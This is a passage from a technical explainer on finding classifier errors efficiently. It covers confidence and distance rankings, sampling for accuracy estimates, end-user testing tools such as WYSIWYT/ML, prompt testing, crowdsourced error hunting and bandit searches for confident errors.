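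Published results for distance-based surprise conflict. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, it performs nearly as well as the confidence scores in most comparisons. In tests by Li and colleagues, it does no better than random order. The difference probably arises because Li and colleagues first turned the scores into a coverage measure, which divides the range of surprise into intervals and favors inputs that fill a new interval. This puts familiar inputs near the front along with surprising ones. Kim and colleagues wanted this mixture because they were trying to build varied test sets, but it is a bad way to find failures early.

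### Adding distance to doubt

Confidence scores and distance scores miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. Li and colleagues' 2026 method does this using an input's neighborhood in the network's second-to-last layer. For each label, it measures the distance from the input within which a fixed share of that label's training examples lie. A shorter distance means the label has a higher density around the input.

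From these densities the method calculates two scores:

ambiguity = P(strongest rival label | input) / P(predicted label | input)

atypicality = 1 / density of the predicted label at the input

Suppose two labels are equally common. At one input, the predicted label has a density of 4 and its rival a density of 3. The ambiguity is 0.75, which is high, and the atypicality is 0.25, which is low. At another input, the densities are 0.04 and 0.001. The ambiguity is 0.025, because the predicted label's density is 40 times its rival's, but the atypicality is 25, because hardly any training examples of either label are nearby. The method takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with a weight of 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality.

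Li and colleagues tested this on four image collections and two text collections, each in a clean version, a corrupted version (with blur or typing errors, for example) and a version in which half the inputs came from *adversarial attacks*, small changes designed to make the network fail. Against 22 other orderings, the combined score came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. These are the averages over the six collections, where random order scores about 50:

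| Version | Gini score | Ambiguity and atypicality |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| Corrupted | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| Half adversarial | 65.7 | 72.4 |

The scores are also lower in the last two rows because even a perfect order scores less when more inputs are wrong. If half of the inputs are wrong, the maximum score is 75.

The combined score consistently performs best, but by a small margin on clean and corrupted data. Most of the gain on adversarial data comes from three of the image collections, where the Gini score was close to random. On clothing photographs, for instance, the combination raised performance from 51.6 to 66.8. Ambiguity generally contributes most of the combined score's performance, and on a collection with 100 kinds of image, Li and colleagues reduced the weight on atypicality to 0.01. Many of the other elaborate methods in the comparison did worse on average than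 the simple confidence scores.

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* compares the final network's predictions with those of up to 30 copies saved during training. It prioritizes inputs whose predicted probabilities changed most and whose top two labels have similar probabilities. The method had the best overall ranking in 13 of the 14 combinations of dataset and network. Its biggest gains were on movie reviews, and it did slightly worse than plain confidence on one image network. Neither 2026 study compares its method with the other's.

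Users of a finished product usually can't apply either method, because one requires the training data and the network's internal activations, and the other requires the saved copies. Computing time is less of an obstacle. The method of Li and colleagues took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per collection, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the Gini score, but labeling thousands of documents by hand takes much longer. Sorting by lowest confidence is still a good choice for someone who sees only labels and probabilities.

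### Do the findings hold for models of code?

Most of the evidence on neural networks comes from image collections. Asgari and colleagues tested how much of it also holds for language models that classify program code. They used 17 models on three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, detecting security vulnerabilities, and identifying kinds of *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts that will make the code harder to maintain. They computed seven scores for each output, including confidence, the Gini score and surprise, and combined them with 12 ways of choosing outputs. They also tested simple random sampling, which needs no score.

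All 13 strategies involve chance. Twelve of them use the scores to decide which outputs are more likely to enter the sample or to divide the outputs into groups, and none just takes the top of the list. The study therefore doesn't show how many failures a plain ranking would have found. What it does allow is a comparison of two goals on the same samples, finding failures and estimating the model's overall accuracy. The table gives results for 200 checks. Each cell lists code comparison first, then technical debt, then vulnerabilities:

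| Strategy and score | Failures found | Error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 41, 80, 77 | 2.5, 3.4, 3.4 |
| KCenterHT, confidence | 42, 80, 76 | 1.9, 2.8, 3.1 |
| SUPS, confidence | 44, 89, 83 | 2.6, 3.2, 3.7 |
| DeepEST, confidence | 76, 102, 95 | 5.6, 8.2, 8.5 |
| RHC-S, margin | 92, 102, 94 | 11.1, 10.5, 13.9 |

KCenterHT divides the outputs into bands by score and samples at random within each band. SUPS draws each output with a probability proportional to its score. DeepEST chooses adaptively, favoring outputs similar to those it has already selected but also picking some at random. RHC-S also favors high scores and never draws the same output twice. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and a small margin is a sign of doubt.

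The findings about failures on images largely held for code. DeepEST and RHC-S, which were among the best strategies for finding failures on images, were the best on code. Confidence and margin were the most reliable scores, while surprise was less predictable. RHC-S with distance-based surprise found 97 failures in the code-comparison task but only 68 in the vulnerability task, fewer than random sampling found there.

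The findings about estimating accuracy on images held only partly for code. Simple random sampling had often been among the best methods on images, but KCenterHT and a similar method did better on code. Both came from the statistics literature, and Asgari and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use them for testing neural networks.

The gains in failures found are much smaller than the eighteenfold gain on news stories. One reason is that these models are often wrong, so random checks find many failures. In the vulnerability task, 77 of 200 random checks found a failure, so even a perfect selection could have found only 2.6 times as many. The models' confidence may also be a weaker clue there, since the five models answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 46% to 69% of the time.

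### One sample for two purposes

In the table, the strategies that found the most failures also gave the worst estimates of accuracy. The mailbox example from the beginning, with 200 errors among 10,000 messages and time for 330 checks, shows why. Suppose 500 messages have low confidence and 120 of them are in the wrong folder. The other 80 errors are among the 9,500 with high confidence.

The owner can check a different share of each group and still estimate the overall error rate, by weighting each group's result by its size:

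estimated error rate = (500/10,000) × (share wrong in the low-confidence sample) + (9,500/10,000) × (share wrong in the high-confidence sample)

How well this works depends on how the owner divides the 330 checks:

| Low-confidence checks | High-confidence checks | Failures found, on average | Typical error of the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 (simple random sample) | About 313 | 7 | 0.8 |
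| 65 | 265 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 30 | 72 | 1.6 |

The last division finds ten times as many failures as random sampling, but it leaves only 30 checks for 95% of the mailbox, so the formula for the overall error rate is right on average but unreliable in any one use. In about 78% of cases, those 30 checks find no error, and the owner estimates the rate at about 1.2% instead of 2%. If they find one, that error stands for 317 messages, and the estimate rises to about 4.4%.

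The middle division beats random sampling at both tasks. It is nearly optimal for estimating accuracy, because it puts extra checks where results vary most while still covering the rest of the mailbox. Choosing it in advance requires a rough idea of each group's error rate. SUPS similarly favors doubtful outputs slightly, and in two of the three code tasks it found somewhat more failures than random sampling, with about the same error in its estimates.

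An owner who checks the 330 messages with the lowest confidence, all of them in the low-confidence group, finds about 79 errors, or more if lower confidence also goes with more errors within that group. But the 9,500 other messages then have no chance of being selected, so no weighting of the results can estimate how many of them are wrong.

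## Can ordinary users systematically test an assistant that learns from them?

When a user moves a message to another folder, a mail sorter that learns from such corrections may pick up a new pattern and start filing other messages differently. In 2011, Kulesza and colleagues described such an assistant as a program that both labels messages and gathers the training data for its next version. Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume that test results for the old one don't carry over. The user, who is the only available oracle, therefore has to keep testing.

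Their example is Adam, an ethnographer who sorts passages from interview transcripts into categories, which takes days or weeks. An assistant learns his categories from examples and sorts the remaining passages. If it sorts them badly, his research findings may be invalid, but rereading everything would use up the time the assistant was supposed to save. Without any help, Adam can only test *ad hoc*, by judging whatever outputs he happens to notice. He has no way to decide what to check next or to tell how much he has left unchecked. Systematic testing requires a measure of how much he has tested and a way to find outputs that would increase that measure if he checked them.

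### Check marks in a grade book

The approach comes from research on spreadsheets, whose creators are also usually untrained in testing. *What you see is what you test* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 1998) introduced a method, known as WYSIWYT, for testing spreadsheets and similar programs. *End-User Software Engineering* (Burnett, Cook and Rothermel, 2004) explains it with a teacher's grade book. When the teacher sees a correct value, she puts a check mark in the cell. The program works out which links between formulas produced that value and counts them as tested. A cell's border changes from red through purple to blue as she tests more of the links that lead into it, and a bar at the top shows the percentage tested for the whole sheet.

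If she marks a value as wrong, the program shades the cells that contributed to it, using a darker shade for cells that contributed to several wrong values. In the example, the mistake is in a course average whose weights don't add up to 100%. Once she edits that formula, every link that depends on it becomes untested again, so the colors show what she needs to recheck. She can also press the Help-Me-Test button to search for input values that would exercise untested links.

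Rothermel, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm*, found that people tested better with the method, even without training in testing theory, and were less overconfident. Groce and colleagues cite the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko's explanation of how overconfidence can sustain itself: people who skip careful testing save time, and the few errors they notice anyway convince them that they are good at catching errors.

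A mail sorter has no formulas whose links a program could count, so extending the method to classifiers required another definition of "tested".

### Nine electricity bills and a school newsletter

Kulesza and colleagues based their definition on similarity. Their system, WYSIWYT/ML, has four functions, and the first is to suggest which outputs to check. It puts a green square beside each message, with a stronger color for a higher priority. Three versions of the system each use one of the rankings from the previous section: low confidence, distance from the training messages and lack of informative words. The square also shows the reason for the priority. In the confidence version, for example, it contains a pie chart of each label's probability. Users can follow or ignore the suggestions, and can mark any label as right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong.

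The system then extends each judgment to similar messages with the same label. These *inferred tests* appear as gray marks, which the user can overrule. Two messages count as similar if their cosine similarity is above 0.05. This is a lenient threshold, since messages with no words in common have a similarity of 0.

*Test coverage* is the share of outputs that the user has judged or that an inferred test covers. Groce and colleagues illustrate it with ten outputs, nine of them similar. Suppose the nine are electricity bills in the "Invoices" folder and the tenth is a school newsletter in "Travel". If the user judges any one bill, the judgment extends to the other eight and coverage is 90%. Judging only the newsletter gives 10% coverage, and judging both the newsletter and one bill gives 100%.

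Now suppose the sorter put one of the bills in "Receipts" instead. Finding that this bill is in the wrong folder is no evidence that the eight in "Invoices" are misfiled, and approving one of those eight is no evidence that "Receipts" is correct, so an inferred test requires the same label as well as similar content. One judgment on a bill in "Invoices" now covers 80% of the messages, and full coverage takes three judgments.

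The last function is to warn the user when the assistant does something that earlier tests don't cover. The system recalculates coverage whenever the user judges an output or a new message arrives. If the owner had reached 100% with two judgments and the sorter then moved an unjudged bill to "Receipts", coverage would drop to 90%. If five unfamiliar messages in Portuguese arrived instead, coverage would drop to 10 out of 15, or 67%. A drop means that nobody has checked anything like the new labels, which may still be correct.

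The warning misses errors that arise when the owner changes their mind about where messages belong. If the owner decides that household bills should go into a new folder from now on, all nine bills are in the wrong place, but coverage stays at 100% because it depends on the messages and their labels, which have not changed.

### Ten minutes with 200 messages

The 48-person study described earlier tested the first three functions. Kulesza and colleagues recruited the participants at a university, and none majored in computer science. The assistant had learned from 120 newsgroup messages about cars, motorcycles, computers and religion, and it labeled new messages with 85% accuracy. Every participant used all four versions of the interface, each with a different set of 200 messages. Three versions had a ranking and inferred tests, and the fourth had neither. The 2014 paper by Groce and colleagues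 reports the same study, so the two papers provide one piece of evidence about users.

| Version | Failures found, of about 30 | Helpfulness, out of 7 | Perceived success, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Greatest distance first | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Fewest informative words first | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| No guidance | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

All three guided versions did significantly better than the unguided one on all three measures. The significance tests didn't compare the guided versions with each other, so their order is less certain. With guidance, people who tested more messages found more failures, about one more for every 12 extra tests. The study found no such relationship for people who tested without guidance.

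The participants were poor judges of how many failures they had missed. Without guidance, they found about a fifth of the failures, yet they rated their success slightly above the middle of the scale. They felt most successful with the ranking by informative words, although they found slightly fewer failures with it than with the other two rankings.

The guided versions also included inferred tests, which may have saved participants from reading messages that were probably fine. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the rankings.

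### What a gray check mark is worth

Participants made about 55 judgments per session, which inferred tests extended to a total of 117 messages. Two people reached 100% coverage. When Kulesza and colleagues applied the judgments to a larger collection of 1,448 messages, the average participant's judgments covered 623.

How useful this is depends on how often the inferred tests are correct. The answer is very different for approvals and disapprovals:

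| Mark | Participants' marks that were correct | Inferred marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right, including "maybe right" | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong | 77% | 19% |
| Maybe wrong | 43% | 19% |

The assistant was right 85% of the time, so approving every message without any user input would have been correct 85% of the time, compared with 92% for inferred approvals. Inferred approval therefore reduced the share of wrong labels from about 15% to 8%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Inferred disapproval was barely informative, since 19% of the messages it marked were wrong, compared with 15% of all messages.

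Part of this asymmetry would remain even if users never made a mistake. Suppose ten similar messages have the same label and one label is wrong. If the user checks one of the nine correct messages, the system infers nine approvals, eight of them correct. If the user happens to check the wrong one, the system infers nine disapprovals, all of them mistaken. More generally, if k of n similar messages have a wrong label, then

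share of inferred approvals that are correct = (n − k − 1) / (n − 1)

share of inferred disapprovals that are correct = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Inferred disapprovals are therefore reliable only when errors occur in groups of similar items, like the 60 misfiled newsletter issues in the mailbox example. If the system grouped only those issues together, one disapproval would correctly mark the other 59 as errors. A threshold as lenient as 0.05 is likely to mix them with correctly filed messages. Kulesza and colleagues suggest trying a different threshold for disapprovals.

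Users' marks may have made the inferred disapprovals less reliable. In pilot interviews, some people said they used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back to a message. This can't be the whole explanation, because disapprovals inferred from a plain "wrong" were just as unreliable.

The mistaken disapprovals did little harm, since there were only about seven inferred disapprovals per session and participants had to look at just five or six extra messages. Mistaken approvals are more serious because they discourage the user from looking. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that participants could "safely skip" the approved messages when looking for errors. That is reasonable advice for deciding what to read next, since those messages are wrong less often than average. But the 55 or so inferred approvals in a session would include four or five of the roughly 30 wrong labels in the whole set. If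 Adam needs nearly all his passages in the right categories, a full coverage bar doesn't prove that they are.

Testing also did little to improve the assistant, whose accuracy rose by an average of 3% after it trained on the participants' approvals and corrections. In another study that Kulesza and colleagues cite, people instead spent ten minutes telling a classifier which words and phrases went with each label. They entered only about 32, but accuracy rose by 5%.

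### Sharing the testing

Families and departments often share an assistant and could also share the work of testing it. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011), in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, tried this with 48 other students, none of them computer science majors. Each student used the confidence version of WYSIWYT/ML to test four sets of nearly 200 messages, spending ten minutes on each set. They worked alone on one set. On the others, they could see the marks of one, six or 11 earlier testers.

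Shinsel and colleagues used the earlier testers' marks from the previous study instead of having those testers present, and left out one person who had done almost three times as well as anyone else. The single partner was the median performer, and the group of six included every second person in order of performance, so that each group size had a similar mix of good and bad testers.

| Earlier testers | Errors found in total | Errors left | Errors found per ten minutes of testing | Wrong labels the earlier testers approved |
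|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 12.7 | – |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.9 |

The fourth column shows the number of errors found divided by total testing time, including that of the earlier testers. Going from six earlier testers to 11 took another 50 minutes of work and found only 2.3 more errors. Testers spent most of that time judging messages that someone else had already judged. For a collection this small, the total time is hard to justify. Twelve people spent two hours in total, while one person working at the usual pace of 55 judgments in ten minutes could have judged all 200 messages in about 36 minutes. Sharing makes more sense for larger collections, or when people would check some of the outputs anyway.

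Repeated judgments did improve reliability. Majority judgments matched the true labels 88% of the time with one tester, 91% with six and 94% with 11. But the group of six approved more wrong labels than the single tester or the group of 11. Shinsel and colleagues think this happened because six people judged many more messages than one person did, but each message got too few judgments for others to outvote a mistake. They suggest having later testers check the outputs on which earlier ones disagreed.

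The number of errors found may be a little too high. With 11 earlier testers, this group found 22.5 errors and approved 6.9, which adds up to more than the 28 or so errors in a set. Some errors must therefore be in both counts, probably because one person marked them as wrong and most of the others approved them. A later user who looked only at the majority's verdict would miss those errors.

Shinsel and colleagues found no sign that people did less work because others had already done some, since participants made about as many tests in a group as alone. With 11 earlier testers, 87% of their tests were on messages the group had already judged, up from 49% with one earlier tester. Shinsel and colleagues took this as a sign that people spent more effort checking the judgments of larger groups. But the 11 testers had covered 80% of the messages, so even someone choosing at random would mostly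 have picked messages that had already been judged. Participants also reported less frustration in groups of six or 11 than alone, although the overall difference between the four conditions wasn't statistically significant.

The study also found a conflict between coverage and finding errors. Participants could sort their messages by priority, and those who kept this sorting on for longer found about as many errors as the others did with the next larger group. They may have been better testers, since nobody assigned them to use the sorting. But they also covered less, because the messages at the top of the list were unusual and a judgment on an unusual message extends to few others. Judging typical messages fills the coverage bar faster, but those are the messages a classifier is most likely to get right. The bar is therefore a poor target, though it is useful for showing which parts of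 a collection nobody has looked at.

### Would anyone do this unasked?

Both studies asked people to spend ten minutes finding an unfamiliar assistant's mistakes. Kulesza and colleagues say they didn't test whether people would do this without being asked. They expect people to test when the benefits seem worth the effort, and they designed the system for users whose work depends on knowing where the assistant goes wrong. The messages were also written by strangers in 1994, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the newsgroup where the message's sender had posted it. People might judge their own mail more accurately, but they might also be less willing to spend ten minutes on it.

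The studies covered only a user's first session with a new assistant and didn't test the coverage warning, which is meant for an assistant that keeps changing. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that their studies can't properly capture a classifier that constantly evolves to suit one person, so the evidence is weakest on the problem that motivated the method.

Research on spreadsheets provides some indirect evidence about motivation. An *assertion* is a rule, such as "this grade must be between 0 and 100", that the program checks continuously. Assertions are useful for testing but unpopular, so Wilson, Burnett and colleagues studied whether ordinary users could be enticed to enter them. Their *surprise-explain-reward* strategy relies on curiosity. When the user presses Help-Me-Test, the program also adds guessed rules, most of them obviously wrong. A user who wonders where they came from can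 point at one to read an explanation, and a user who corrects one may see a red circle appear around a real mistake.

According to *End-User Software Engineering*, users often ignored the guessed rules for the first several minutes, but almost all of them eventually paid attention and used the rules effectively. Similarly, Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering: Empirical Results to Date* reports that people first tested with their own values as far as they could, then turned to the Help-Me-Test button when that became difficult and used it often afterward. These findings suggest that a well-timed prompt can get people to test more while they are already working on a spreadsheet, but they don't show that people would stop reading their mail to test a mail sorter.

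### Testing instructions instead of labels

People often adapt a language model by rewriting its *prompt*, here meaning the standing instructions it receives with every input. An edit takes seconds, and by Groce and colleagues' standard each edit creates a new program to test. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five people who build prompt-based applications and found that much of their testing was informal. One described sessions in which three developers tried about 100 queries and settled on a prompt if the results looked good. Another said that human review was feasible only about once a month.

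Lee and Kahng built a tool that makes this testing more systematic. Unlike a mail sorter with thousands of messages to test, a new chatbot may have no inputs yet, so the tool uses a language model to write some that are likely to be ambiguous under the current prompt. Suppose a bank's chatbot should answer only financial questions, and it refuses to say how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The user marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason. The tool then generates three similar questions for the user to judge, suggests a change to the prompt and runs the new version on all the saved tests. It shows the old and new answers side by side so the user can see whether fixing one failure has caused another.

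The similar questions serve much the same purpose as inferred tests, except that the user judges them. This avoids the unreliable guesses that WYSIWYT/ML made when it extended a disapproval to other messages. The tool does infer judgments later, when a language model provisionally marks the new answers based on the user's earlier marks. The user can overrule these provisional marks. Such a model can itself need testing. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users try out and refine an AI judge's criteria before using it on a larger collection.

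Lee and Kahng tested their tool with 16 university students, who wrote prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site. Each student used the full tool for one site and a plain version for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. In the plain version, they had to think of their own test inputs. Afterwards, they labeled 20 real comments for each site as acceptable or problematic, so that Lee and Kahng could measure how well the model's decisions matched the students' own.

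| Measure | Full tool | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the test set | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of test inputs that exposed a failure | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Failures exposed per person | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Match with the student's own labels (F1 score) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The *F1 score* combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is a perfect match. The difference in F1 scores was statistically significant, so the students ended up with prompts that better reflected what they wanted. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from testing, because the full tool also suggested changes to the prompt and the plain version didn't. The failure rate probably overstates how well the tool finds different problems. Once a student had found a failure, the tool generated similar inputs to check whether it would happen again, so several failures could have the same cause. The tests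 still covered a somewhat wider range of comments, 58% of the study's 24 categories compared with 49%, partly because there were more tests.

A simulation gives a better idea of how the tool finds failures. Lee and Kahng replaced the users with fixed rules for deciding which comments were acceptable. About 64% of the inputs the tool generated exposed a failure, compared with 3% of those from a model prompted for typical inputs. Over eight rounds of testing and revision, the moderation prompts' accuracy rose from 41% to 59%, but more than half of that gain came in the first round.

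The students in this study had all taken a university course in AI or had equivalent experience. The participants in the Oregon State studies had much less technical background, so this newer study is weaker evidence about what ordinary users can do.

*Lexara* (2026) describes a longer trial under more realistic conditions. Lexara is a toolkit for testing language models that use charts to answer questions about data. Six developers of such products at a large technology company used it for two weeks with their own data. They wrote 57 new test cases and ran 38 experiments comparing ten models and six system prompts. But these were professionals with a stake in their own products, and the study asked them to complete an evaluation task every day.

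## How can errors be found when the system is confident?

Checking the least confident outputs first leaves confident errors until last. In the mailbox where 80 of the 200 errors are among 9,500 high-confidence messages, the owner would have to check the other 500 messages before reaching any of those 80. After that, only about one message in 119 is in the wrong folder.

Some confident errors are unavoidable even if the confidence estimates are accurate. With an average confidence of 99.2%, the sorter should misfile about 76 of the 9,500 messages. It is more useful to find a group of similar outputs that are wrong much more often than their confidence implies. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how such a group can arise. Suppose the training photographs for a classifier of cats and dogs include only black dogs and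 only white or brown cats. Color separates the two perfectly in these photographs, so the classifier may rely on color alone and confidently label white dogs as cats.

### A question about missionary pilots

Groce and colleagues tested whether their rankings could find confident errors, using their most accurate classifiers. They counted only failures above a confidence threshold, which they raised in steps. With the threshold above 50%, checking the least confident outputs first was no longer useful. Ranking by distance from the training messages did better. In three of the six combinations of text collection and algorithm, it found confident errors significantly more often than random selection at every threshold from 50% to 90%. Looking for missing informative words beat random selection at some thresholds in two combinations.

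Selecting messages by their distance from the training data worked poorly for naive Bayes on the newsgroup posts. Groce and colleagues suspect this is because the newsgroups overlap, so most failures there come from ambiguity between two topics. A message that is far from all the training messages may still clearly belong to one topic. They had also expected that testing typical examples of each label would reveal confident errors, since a classifier is usually confident about typical examples, but this method found few such errors.

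One of the hardest failures for participants in the user study was a short message asking whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It came from a newsgroup on Christianity, but the classifier confidently labeled it "Computers". The priority in this table runs from 0 to 1:

| Ranking on the screen | Priority of this message | People who found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 0.14 | 9 of 24 |
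| Greatest distance first | 0.58 | 11 of 25 |
| Fewest informative words first | 1.00 | 19 of 23 |

The message contained none of the words that help tell the topics apart, so the ranking by informative words gave it top priority. The distance ranking placed it in the middle because it was fairly similar to other messages about computers. Groce and colleagues chose this message because it was hard to find, so it can't show which ranking is best at finding confident errors in general. But it does show that the rankings miss different errors, and Groce and colleagues suggest combining them.

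### Paying people to fool the classifier

These rankings cover only outputs that already exist. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) instead paid people to look for inputs that a classifier would get wrong. The classifiers detected hate speech and adult content on web pages so that companies could avoid advertising beside it.

Random checking rarely finds the worst kind of error here, a page of hate speech that the classifier labels harmless. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind. Among 20,000 random pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them. Someone who checked all 20,000 pages to find that one would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

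The game took several attempts to get right. At first, workers on the online job market Amazon Mechanical Turk received one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Other people had to judge the pages, which took minutes to hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were playing well. Attenberg and colleagues then showed players the classifier's output immediately. Players began submitting harmless pages it had flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

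The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid players more for errors the classifier made with higher confidence. A page the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one it got wrong with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Players also received a small bonus for pages the classifier got right with low confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a standard check in which student interns judged equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the players' pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of the interns' pages. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors players found were pages the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the standard check were borderline cases.

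These percentages count only the pages that someone had to judge. A player might have looked at dozens of pages before submitting one, and the comparison leaves out that time. The results also don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because players looked wherever they expected to win.

Still, the errors the players found had patterns that a classifier could learn. Attenberg and colleagues trained new classifiers to tell the missed pages from the false alarms, and these did fairly well on errors they hadn't seen. But a classifier trained on errors the players found did badly on errors from the standard check, and vice versa, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error.

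A game like this works only when strangers can judge the answers, which rules out personal e-mail. Photographs are easier for strangers to judge. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded people for finding images that classifiers got wrong.

### Searching one group at a time

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method that searches existing outputs for confident errors. A person only has to judge the outputs it selects. The method requires each output's label and confidence but not the training data. It assumes that confident errors occur in clumps, like the white dogs, and that the available features can distinguish those clumps from other outputs.

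The program first divides the confident outputs into groups. Each group has a short description made of conditions on the features, such as "contains 'issue' but not 'total'". It looks for descriptions that group together outputs similar in both content and confidence, and different from those in other groups. It keeps adding groups until they cover every output.

It then has to decide which group to check next. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the available coins between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. The program checks one output from each group and from then on picks the group with the highest score:

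score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. The second term is a bonus for groups about which little is known. Suppose finding an error earns a reward of 1 and the program has made 15 checks in three groups:

| Group | Checks | Errors found | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
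| B | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The program next checks another output from C, because one correct output is weak evidence about the whole group. If this second output is also correct, C's score falls to 1.67 and the program returns to A.

The full method adjusts this calculation by subtracting a little from the reward for outputs that take longer to judge. It also gives less weight to older results, because each check removes an output from the group and changes what is left. After ten checks in a group of 20, the first result counts 53% as much as the latest one.

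Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three text collections and one collection of cat and dog photographs. For most of these they created the blind spots, for example by removing all dogs except black ones from the training photographs. For a collection of Amazon reviews, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and applied it to reviews of books. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with always checking the most promising group. The method had less regret than selecting at random, checking the least confident outputs first, or using either of two distance rankings, which had the advantage of using the training data. On the photographs, it often checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked a group of white cats.

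These experiments favor the method somewhat. Removing a whole kind of dog from the training data produces the sort of clumped errors that the method assumes. The experiments also counted any prediction with more than 65% confidence as confident. A well-calibrated classifier is wrong about a third of the time at 65% confidence, so some of the errors may not have been very surprising.

The experiments were also generous with checks, allowing 20% of all the confident outputs. Suppose the program divides the 9,500 confident messages in the mailbox into 95 groups of 100. One group contains 60 misfiled newsletter issues and 40 genuine receipts, and the other 20 errors are scattered among the remaining groups. The scoring formula then gives roughly these results:

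| Checks | Errors found by random selection | Errors found by the bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,900 (20%) | 16 | 64 |

With 330 checks, the bonus spreads them over all 95 groups, and the newsletter group gets only seven or eight. With 1,900, the program can return to the newsletters and check them all. Someone with one hour would do better with fewer, larger groups, as long as these still separated the newsletters from most other messages.

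### Is the second newsletter worth as much as the first?

The bandit method earns the same reward for every confident error it finds. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that this doesn't reflect how much someone learns about the classifier. Finding another similar error counts as much as finding a new kind. A cluster of nearly identical errors counts as much as the same number spread across a blind spot, although the spread-out errors show how large the blind spot is. An error on a very rare kind of input counts as much as one on a common kind.

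They propose measuring how well the discovered errors cover the confident outputs:

usefulness = Σ (confidence of output x) × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error)

The sum runs over all the confident outputs. Suppose there are ten, eight newsletters and two flight changes, each with 90% confidence. Two messages have a similarity of 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The first misfiled newsletter adds 0.9 × (1 + 7 × 0.9) = 6.57. A second adds only 0.09, because the first already covers it almost fully. A misfiled flight change would add 1.71, so it is the better second find even though flight changes are less common.

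Bansal and Weld's search method estimates how likely each output is to be wrong and picks the one with the largest expected gain in coverage. On their own versions of the same four datasets, it scored 24% to 46% higher on coverage than the bandit method. Its score was 48% to 74% of that of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance. The bandit method did worse than checking the least confident of these outputs first. On the photographs, most of the first five errors it found were striped cats near what looked like a cage.

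Bansal and Weld expected the bandit method to do badly because it was designed for a different goal. The better measure depends on what the checker wants. For the mailbox owner, finding the 60th misfiled newsletter is as useful as finding the first, but someone deciding whether to use a company's image classifier learns little from a third error on a striped cat.

The coverage measure also has a weakness, because it gives credit for every output similar to a discovered error, even if that output is correct. One misfiled receipt similar to 100 correctly filed ones would therefore seem to explain all 100. WYSIWYT/ML's inferred disapprovals were unreliable for much the same reason.

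Some later work combines algorithms with human ingenuity. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program learns simple rules that approximate when the classifier is confident, and workers try to think of cases that contradict them. Given the rule "white animals are cats", for example, a worker would look for white animals that aren't cats.

### From single errors to error slices

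If confident errors occur in clumps, it may be more efficient to look for the clumps themselves. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice as a group S for which

average loss in S > average loss overall + ε

where ε is a chosen margin. The members should also have something in common that a person can recognize. *Loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. With a margin of 20 percentage points and an overall error rate of 2%, the group of 60 misfiled newsletters and 40 receipts easily qualifies. A group with an error rate of 10% doesn't, although it is five times as bad as average.

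The bandit method collects correct answers as it runs. Most methods for finding slices need them from the start, so those methods suit developers better than the owner of a mailbox.

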